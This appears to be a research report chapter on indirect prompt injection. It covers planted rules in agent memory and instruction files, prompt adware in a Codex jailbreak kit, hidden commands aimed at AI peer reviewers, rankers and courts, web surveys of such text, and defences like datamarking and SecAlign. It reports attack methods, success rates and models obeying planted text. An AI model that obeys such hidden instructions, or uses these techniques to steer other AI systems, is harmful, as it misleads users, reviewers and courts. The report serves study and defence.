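In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the text files that coding agents load. They had briefly tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite these files by showing them outside text, but couldn't do it easily. *Hidden in Memory* reports high success rates, though its simple attack also mostly failed on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The difference may be because instruction files are better protected than a memory tool, or because Gadgil and colleagues didn't search as hard for wording that works.

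The researchers then wrote the planted text directly into the files. Under one rule, the agent was to recommend an American Express card in any answer about money. When the researchers asked how to manage everyday spending, GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials, GPT-5.2 in four, Claude Haiku 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

Ten trials is a small number, and this rule was easy to spot. Its text described it as extremely important, and it contradicted another rule in the same workspace, which required the agent to stay neutral between brands. Opus pointed out both problems but left the rule in place, offering to delete it if the user agreed. In a longer test with three sessions, the rule remained at the end of nine of ten runs with Opus, so a user who then switched to a weaker model could still get the advertisement.

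### Prompt adware

Users often copy instruction files from strangers, and in November 2026 the security company Check Point reported that one such file came with an advertisement. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) introduced the term "prompt adware" for changing an agent's trusted instructions for commercial purposes.

Haiou, Chinese for "seagull", is a free package that jailbreaks Codex. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) explains that it also changes the agent's global instruction file. After that, a user who typed "hi" or "are you there?" got an advertisement for a paid service that passes requests on to AI models. Codex is not officially available in mainland China, so people who want the jailbreak may also want such a service. Check Point thinks the free package exists to find customers for it.

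The package was released in July, and 403 people had starred it on GitHub by early November. Stars suggest interest, but nobody has published how many people saw the advertisement. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) says that Check Point did not see Haiou steal any data and does not know the advertised service to be malicious. The developer apparently also tried Claude Code, which recognised the injection and declined to follow it.

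Haiou's users installed the file themselves, so training an agent to distrust web pages would not have protected them. They could see the advertisement, but the same method could make an agent prefer one supplier in its technical advice, which would be much harder to notice.

### Remedies for memory

The simplest remedy is to show the user what the assistant has saved. In Rehberger's tests, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, and clicking on it revealed the new entries. Copilot and most other assistants have a settings page where users can read and delete saved memories. Microsoft advises people to check that page, and to look at where a summary button leads before clicking it. These measures rely on the user's attention. A system like Mem0 may also save notes after the conversation has moved on, when there is no answer to attach a notice to.

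Asking users before saving a memory lets them decide at the right moment. Rehberger recommended that an assistant stop using tools automatically once a conversation contains outside text, or let the user approve the result first. He also proposed limiting how many memories it can add at once. People would probably click yes out of habit if they were asked often, so it makes sense to ask only when outside text is present.

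A developer can also tell the model not to follow instructions in documents to save memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, a plain warning barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories. A warning refined by automated search cut that rate to 1.2% while still letting users save things on purpose. When the researchers redesigned the attack using knowledge of the refined warning, the rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6.

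Recording where a note came from doesn't require the model to detect a trick. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives a classifier the user's message without any attached document. The classifier determines whether the user wanted something remembered, and whether that information is in the message or only in the document. A command planted in the document has no effect at this step because the classifier never receives it. But the summary button would get around this check, since its prompt arrives as the user's message. To prevent that, the software would also have to record that a link supplied the words.

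Expiry limits how long a bad note can do harm. Microsoft suggests that people who have clicked on questionable links clear their assistant's memory from time to time, but this also deletes useful notes. Automatic expiry would matter most for notes that the system always loads. In *MemoryDojo*'s longer series, which mixed several kinds of work, the attack weakened over time in four of the five systems. With Letta, which keeps a core set of notes in the context, the agent still followed the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. An expiry date on the original note would not be enough if the agent had made newer copies, so each copy would need to keep the original's date and source.

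## Hidden text aimed at AI reviewers, graders and screeners

Someone who submits a paper, legal motion or CV to be judged by an AI system can steer that system more easily than someone who plants a note in an assistant's memory. The note has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, while the submitted document is given directly to the model. The submitter also writes most of what the model reads, can guess what question it has to answer, and wants a simple result, such as a higher score.

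The model may still not process every word. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, tested text hidden in the conclusions of papers. One review system usually cut off the conclusion because its context was too short, so the researchers had to add the text to its input themselves. The attacker also runs a risk that the owner of an anonymous web page does not, because the organisers or the court know who submitted the file and can keep it as evidence.

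### Papers that ask for praise

Journals and conferences send papers to other researchers, who recommend whether to accept them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received over 21,000 papers in 2025, and some overworked reviewers let a language model write their reviews.

The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea of hiding messages for AI reviewers to a Twitter post of November 2024 and a research paper of December 2024, both meant to warn that such reviewers could be manipulated this way. In July 2025 the Guardian and Nature reported that researchers were adding invisible text to their own papers, asking AI reviewers for praise or telling them to leave out the negatives.

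Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that some of these messages have remained in papers through publication. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

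Authors who were caught gave various explanations. One said the hidden text was a test of whether reviewers followed the rules, according to Journal Metrics, a website about academic publishing. By that reasoning, the text could affect only reviewers who were already cheating.

The conferences did not accept this excuse for requesting praise. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, quotes the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as comparing it to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. In its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML now forbids any attempt at prompt injection and may reject all of an author's submissions for it, whether or not every co-author knew. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats a hidden prompt as collusion if it results in a positive AI-written review. That wording covers only prompts that work,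 which is odd because the author has done the same thing even if the reviewer never uses AI.

### How much hidden text changes a score

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from three past conferences, with and without a hidden command to write only a positive review. A PDF font links each character code to a shape on the page. They hid the command by changing these links so that people saw something like a copyright notice while software extracted the command.

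They then took the papers a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 and counted how many reached 8, roughly the acceptance level, with the command included. The table shows results for two of the three conferences.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022: below 8 originally | Of these, raised to 8 or more | ICLR 2025: below 8 originally | Of these, raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 94.1% | 59.7% | 25.8% |
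| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.3% | 68.2% | 9.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 65.4% | 13.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 63.3% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The models differ at least as much in how generously they score papers without any attack. Gemini 3 Flash gave 87% of the ICLR papers at least 8 to begin with, so the command promoted only about 8% of all the papers in that set, compared with 29% of the NeurIPS set. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rarely gave any paper an 8, which makes it harder to raise a paper to that score. But GPT-5.4 raised its score by any amount for only 7% to 13% of the low-scoring papers, and ordinary variation may explain some of these rises, since the measure ignores falls.

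The main test used the same well-known command on every model. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording mattered most, so GPT-5.4's resistance to one wording does not show that it would resist others. Repeating the command did not consistently help. Placing it at the end of the paper worked best, raising 87% of low-scoring papers to a score of at least 8, but a system with a short context is most likely to cut off text there.

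An author can also raise a paper's score without hiding any text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested rewording only a paper's abstract, leaving the science unchanged. The strongest version raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and over half the time when the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

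GPT-5.4 Mini was therefore open to persuasive wording, although the hidden command had never lifted a paper to 8 with that model. Claims often worked better than orders on shopping assistants too. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, made a reviewer model more resistant to hidden prompts by training it against a second model that kept generating new ones. However, a reworded abstract contains no hidden prompt and looks much like normal editing. A rule against such rewording would be hard to write, since authors are supposed to make their abstracts appealing.

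### Scoring one document or comparing several

An AI judge can score each document alone, as in these experiments, or compare documents by choosing the better of two, picking the best of a group or ranking a whole list. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons, using short passages from a web-search test.

The researchers asked a model which passage best answered a query, added one of two commands to a passage it had not chosen, and asked again. The first command told the model to name that passage as the best. The second changed the criteria for judging relevance so that the model would choose that passage. The table shows how often the altered passage came first, with 4,096 trials planned for each combination.

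| Model | Two passages, direct order | Two passages, new criteria | Best of four, direct order | Best of four, new criteria | Ranking of four, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
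| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | No valid rankings |

Larger models tended to be easier to sway, particularly with new criteria, perhaps because applying the attacker's criteria takes a fairly capable model. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen3 model, which followed the direct order 99.9% of the time when choosing between two passages.

Flan-T5 is an older type of model, in which one part processes the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps it detect text that does not belong. Flan-T5 could not produce a valid ranked list in this test, but it ranked ordinary search results nearly as well as much larger models did, so its resistance to such text is not just a sign of incompetence.

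The researchers also tested an extreme case, in which they planted commands in every irrelevant passage among the top 100 search results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Llama-3.3-70B's ranking fell from 0.73 to as low as 0.07. A plain keyword search scored 0.51, so using the AI judge in this case was far worse than leaving it out.

Yin and colleagues did not test scoring one passage at a time, so their study can't show whether scoring or comparing is safer. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini, so the two studies can be roughly compared. When the model scored papers separately, it raised the scores of between 12% and 58% of low-scoring papers to at least 8, depending on the conference. In the comparisons in the table, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

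That suggests comparisons are easier to sway, but the two studies differ in other ways. The passages averaged about 56 words, so the command made up much of the text, whereas a command in a research paper is surrounded by thousands of words. Yin and colleagues found that attacks generally worked better on shorter documents. Their commands were also written specifically for ranking. Llama-3.3-70B was easy to sway in both studies. It raised its score for every low-scoring paper from two of the three conferences, though there were only about 30 such papers.

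Cheating also harms honest candidates more directly when a model compares candidates with each other, because a cheat who moves up pushes an honest candidate down. If the model scores each candidate separately, an honest candidate keeps the same score and loses out only if places are limited.

### Job applications and exams

Much of the discussion of hidden text in hiring and teaching relies on individual cases. The security company JetStream Security notes that a Connecticut judge cited reports of hidden text in CVs and in a professor's exam questions. The law firm Mintz warned employers about the risk in *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), using a Brazilian court case as its example. These accounts show that people try the method, but not how often it works.

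The experiments on papers and search results are a partial guide to CV screening. Software that scores CVs one by one has the same problem as an AI reviewer, and software that picks a shortlist has the same problem as a ranker. But a CV is longer than a search passage and much shorter than a paper, so neither set of figures applies directly. An employer could test its own system by running the same CVs through it with and without hidden text, as Li and colleagues did with papers.

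In exam questions, it is the examiner who writes the hidden text and a student's AI assistant that reads it, so the text can reveal that the student used AI.

### Court filings

In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* (November 2025), the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel described how hidden text might affect a court that used AI to process filings. He imagined a summary that stressed one side's argument and ignored the other's, an automated check that approved a defective filing, and a case that moved ahead of others because invisible text labeled it urgent. He called this a thought exercise, said he was not a security expert, and hoped to be proved wrong.

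On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court with tiny white text at the beginning and end. In that text, he told any AI system to agree with the filing and treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. Judge Walter Spader was reviewing the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more messages, including, on the morning of the hearing, a link to a cartoon.

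On 6 August Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. The case continues. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, reports that the judge compared the text to speaking to the court without the other side present. The judge also noted that Connecticut's new rule on AI requires people to check a tool's output, and so does not cover tampering with its input. He relied instead on the duty of honesty that litigants have always owed a court.

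Elliott said he had been auditing the court. In an email quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he argued that only two outcomes were possible. If the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if it did use AI, the text would confirm it. The first claim was wrong, since a person found the text. The second is doubtful, because an AI tool that followed the hidden instructions would have produced a summary in his favour without necessarily revealing why. He also overlooked the defendant's lawyers, who might have run his filing through their own AI system.

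In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden text instructing AI not to challenge their documents. Lee and Wood (2026) explain in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that Galileu, the court's AI system, detected the hidden text before it could reach the model. The court referred both lawyers to the bar and imposed a fine of about US$16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake in the case. Other tools might not have caught the text. Techdirt reports that in lawyers' informal tests, some models pointed out hidden text and others did not.

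### Traps set by the organisers

Conference organisers have also hidden text in papers to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. It then added invisible instructions to every paper, telling a model to include two specific phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

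The organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

possible pairs. A reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

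The trap probably missed many other reviewers who broke the ban. It mainly catches people who give the whole PDF to a model and paste the answer into the form, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The 506 who were caught would be 22.5% of those under the ban only if it had covered about 2,250 of the more than 17,000 reviewers.

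NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026, and reviewers complained. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the hidden text after converting a PDF to a Word document. He blamed the authors and initially rejected their paper, then withdrew his objection when he found the same text in another paper. He argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML trap, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

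One phrase NeurIPS planted was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. A match with it would prove much less than a match with one of ICML's random pairs, unless the organisers combined it with rarer wording or other evidence.

### Legitimate trap or misconduct

A hidden prompt asking for praise is a poor trap for reviewers who use AI. If it works, it produces a favourable review that looks like any other, so the author benefits and nobody learns that the reviewer cheated. A hidden request to include an unusual phrase exposes the reviewer without improving the score. In an interview in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), one author who had hidden a self-serving prompt conceded that they would now choose a different kind. They still thought a trap had to be sneaky, because a reviewer who noticed it could work around it.

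It is less clear whether authors may hide prompts only to detect AI reviewers. The same article reports that ICML accepted such prompts. ICML's 2026 rules ban all prompt injection by authors and mention no exception for detection. They define prompt injection as text intended "to manipulate LLMs", which could include a request for a harmless phrase. A ban is the better rule now that organisers plant detection prompts themselves. Organisers can use the same method on every paper, check the matches and tell a confused reviewer who planted the text, while an author has a stake in the outcome and no authority to investigate.

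The organisers' traps also depend on the weakness that dishonest authors exploit. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. GPT-5.4, however, mostly resisted Li and colleagues' demand for a positive review. A model may refuse to inflate a score but still follow a harmless request in the same invisible text. If developers train models to ignore such requests too, reviewers who paste AI-written reviews will be harder to catch.

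## How common hidden instructions are and how often they work

The cases from courts and conferences show that people hide instructions for AI systems, but not how often they do it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched a large part of the public web for hidden instructions and then tested whether language models followed them.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

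The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including many variations of an order to ignore earlier instructions.

A matching phrase is weak evidence of an actual instruction, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same words. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of similar ones, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system. Fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches passed. The researchers found more instructions through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers.

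| Source | Matches | Confirmed instructions | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

(Some sites turned up in more than one source.) Only Common Crawl can give a rate, because the researchers retrieved nothing from the other two except matches:

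1,200,000,000 / 9,676 ≈ 124,000

About one page in 124,000 therefore contained an instruction of this kind. A user's chance of encountering one may be quite different, because an assistant fetches pages relevant to a question, not random ones. The instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job boards and shops had higher rates even among fairly popular sites.

### Counting pages or counting sites

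The 9,676 Common Crawl pages belong to 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. Site owners' own text accounted for 7,491 of the pages and 179 of the sites. An owner can add an instruction to every page by changing one setting, so it makes more sense to count this text by site, since each site represents roughly one decision. On a job board, each advertisement may come from a different employer, so counting pages is better. Text from such contributors appeared on 2,058 pages at 25 sites.

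Counting sites instead of pages can change which wording looks more common. One wording appeared on 1,463 pages at two sites, and another on 1,019 pages at 1,018 sites, which makes the second about 500 times as common by site. The site count can also mislead. The second wording accounts for half of all the sites in the combined data, but a single owner or piece of software may have put it on all of them, since its totals almost exactly match those for one unusual type of header.

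### Where the instructions are and who writes them

About half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser never displays. An assistant that gets only the page's text would normally not receive them. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible to visitors when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, and 1,583 had disappeared.

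Site owners supplied 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl, and contributors such as employers supplied 18%. Under 2% came from users, for example in comments, so strangers rarely planted text on someone else's site.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim, and some fell into more than one category.

| Aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
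| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but many of these site owners may only want to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. One owner asked for random numbers and then set out terms for anyone training a model on the site. Other instructions were jokes, such as a request for the word "cabbage" five million times and a songwriter's request that AI systems stream a song billions of times instead of learning from it. Some job advertisements included instructions for AI systems to start an application with a phrase that would reveal the use of AI, much like ICML's trap for reviewers.

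About a tenth of the instructions concerned reputation, the aim closest to steering an answer. They included 1,040 that promoted content or a product, 502 that demanded a positive review and 48 that promoted a job candidate. Another 542 told AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject, but these came from two sites.

Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. The researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025, which left out any whose owners had removed it, so this figure doesn't show that instructions usually last.

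### How often models obeyed

The researchers picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials:

| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
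| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, obeyed in 5 of their 800 trials across all formats.

Page structure probably helps because it shows how the author presented the text. HTML marks comments and may include the style setting that hides a paragraph, and a model can use these clues to recognize that the text was not meant for readers. Plain text lacks these clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article. A snapshot may also omit some hidden text, in which case the model never sees it.

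Khodayari and colleagues caution that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. But leaving out the failed trials raises those rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the rate for plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway.

These trials used models without the software that surrounds them in a consumer product. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small June 2026 test of real products. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and gave each assistant its own secret page about them. Hidden text on each page told the assistant to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code unique to that page. The testers checked the server's log to see which assistants had fetched their pages.

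Only one of nine assistants, Mistral's, followed the hidden instructions, adding both the praise and its code. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the hidden text. The log and the codes make the Mistral result convincing, but each assistant was tested only once, and one success in nine trials is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to 48%.

The page also made a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated this claim as fact, including three that had ignored the hidden instruction. This is more understandable because the assistants had been asked what the page said.

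### Surveys by Google and Unit 42

In a search of Common Crawl published in April, Google (2026) looked for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, promotion or harmless guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary. Google found few attempts to steal data and little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published.

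Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Its malicious category covers theft and destruction but not promotion, which is a separate category, so the figure doesn't show that attempts to steer answers became more common.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, gives more worrying examples. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Another site impersonated a betting company and had a footer claiming it was the official site. A spa's website had hidden text asking for a positive review that claimed advantages over competitors.

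Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail and knows of no confirmed case in which such text got an advertisement past a real AI checker. It found that 37.8% of the injections used visible text, far more than in the academic study, but the two samples differ. Unit 42 drew on its company's security monitoring and gave percentages without totals, so its figures can't show how common such pages are.

Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in hidden instructions. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

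### Phishing emails for two readers

Web archives don't include email, and evidence about hidden instructions in email comes mainly from security companies. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Barracuda described a phishing email written for both a person and an AI assistant.

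The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. Its attachment was password-protected, which makes a file harder for security software to inspect, and the password was in the message. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake task to change a supplier's payment details.

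Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant had obeyed. Counting emails that contain hidden characters would not reliably show how common hidden instructions are, because the characters have other uses. Microsoft (2026) found that a phishing campaign used invisible characters, a method known from prompt injection research, only to split words such as "funding" and get past spam filters. That campaign reached 2.37 million messages a weekday, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word ‘funding’ in spam*, so mistaking it for prompt injection would greatly inflate a count.

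### Why laboratory rates are higher

Attacks on memory, rankings and retrieval succeeded more than 90% of the time in some experiments, while models followed only 3.9% of the instructions from real web pages, even in the most favourable format. Much of the gap probably comes from how much effort went into the text. Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 95% fit 54 templates, and nearly all order the model to drop its task. Researchers, by contrast, often revise an attack until it works. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests on GPT and Claude models, and in Caville and colleagues' tests of recommendations, simple attacks or first attempts mostly failed, and revision made a large difference.

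*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models of 2025. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 3.2% succeeded, which is close to the rate for plain text from the web. The participants were trying hard, but their task was also more difficult, because in most scenarios the agent had to take a harmful action and also hide it from the user in its reply.

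A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. If each attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who can test privately needs to publish only the version that worked. The participants also had the advantage of reading the conversation before writing their attack and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this type, not an estimate of how often they happen. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

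The rate also depends on the model. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5%, 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5. A study of a weak model can therefore report a much higher rate than a study of a strong model, even if both use the same text.

Definitions of success vary as well, sometimes within a single paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack by a person counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack counted if the agent completed the attacker's task alone. The success rate can depend just as much on which attempts are included. The 8,648 successes in the competition organised by the company Gray Swan were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging.

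### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss unusual wording, instructions in other languages and text inside images. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to Common Crawl. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The search would probably miss the prompts behind the summary buttons that Microsoft traced to 31 companies, because a company can ask an assistant to remember it without mentioning earlier instructions.

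This kind of search misses false pages that contain no instructions, such as Germain's hot-dog ranking. Counting such pages would mean checking whether their claims are true, which is much harder than searching for a phrase. The figure of one page in 124,000 therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the web could mislead an assistant.

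## Filters and training against planted instructions

Few of the instructions planted on real websites work, but a carefully written one still can. Developers try to make a model less likely to obey them by marking outside text, training the model to give some sources priority over others, or scanning for attacks.

### Marking outside text

The simplest defence is to put symbols, called delimiters, before and after the outside text and instruct the model in the system prompt never to obey anything between them. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can write it into a page, so that the next sentence seems to come after the document has ended. Software can prevent this by choosing a random delimiter for each request or deleting the delimiter from outside text.

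*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) treats delimiters as the most basic form of "spotlighting", which means transforming outside text so that the model can tell it apart. A stronger form, datamarking, repeats a symbol throughout the text. With a caret in place of each space, a line from a camera review becomes

The^battery^lasts^an^hour

The system prompt explains what the caret means. The software adds the carets after the attacker has written his page, so he can't keep them out of his sentences.

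Google tried a variant on its Gemini models, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The software inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body:

The batt^ery last^s an hou^r

This made Gemini less likely to follow planted instructions, and its summaries stayed mostly as good as before. But the researchers found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, which changes how the software splits them into tokens. The model apparently made little use of the marks to tell where the text came from. They expected the defence to work badly in some languages. In Chinese, for example, most words are one or two characters long, so a mark every eight characters would leave most of them whole.

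Marking also relies on the model to act on the warning in the system prompt. Role tags are a kind of marking, and Ye and colleagues found that several models used style more than tags to judge who was speaking.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In April 2024 Eric Wallace and other researchers at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the origin of the ranking that the company's *Model Spec* now sets out. They trained a model on examples with instructions from sources of different authority. The correct answer followed a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicted with higher-ranking ones, in which case the correct answer was the one the model would have given without it. The researchers treated every instruction in a search result or other tool output as conflicting.

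StruQ, a 2024 method from the University of California, Berkeley, combines marking with training. It reserves special tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data, and deletes those tokens from outside text. It then trains the model on examples that have an extra instruction planted in the data, where the correct answer follows only the user's instruction. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also shows the model a wrong answer for each example.

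Suppose a user asks for a summary of a camera review, and the page also contains an order to praise the camera. The training example has three parts:

- The input, x, is the user's request together with the review and the planted order.
- The resistant answer, y⁺, is "The reviewer liked the pictures, but the battery lasted only an hour."
- The obedient answer, y⁻, is "This is the best camera you can buy."

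Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. StruQ uses the ordinary loss for learning from correct answers:

−ln P(y⁺ | x)

SecAlign compares both answers with their probabilities before training, written P₀:

−ln σ( β [ ln(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − ln(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. The table uses β = 0.1 and invented probabilities that are much higher than a real model would give any exact sentence.

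| | Resistant answer | Obedient answer | StruQ loss | SecAlign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 8% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Resistant answer becomes likelier | 6% | 8% | 2.81 | 0.64 |
| Obedient answer also becomes rarer | 6% | 0.8% | 2.81 | 0.54 |

In the second row StruQ's loss has fallen, although the model is still more likely to obey the page than the user. Making the answer that obeys the page less likely reduces SecAlign's loss but not StruQ's. In practice StruQ also makes that answer less likely, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

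A model trained on example attacks may learn to resist those kinds of attack without learning the general rule. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average. Adaptive attacks, which were reworded after each response from the defended model, averaged 41.8%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen as vulnerable.

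Training can also make a model too suspicious, which may be why some Claude models ranked Paeng's earbuds lower when a review contained a hidden instruction to favour them.

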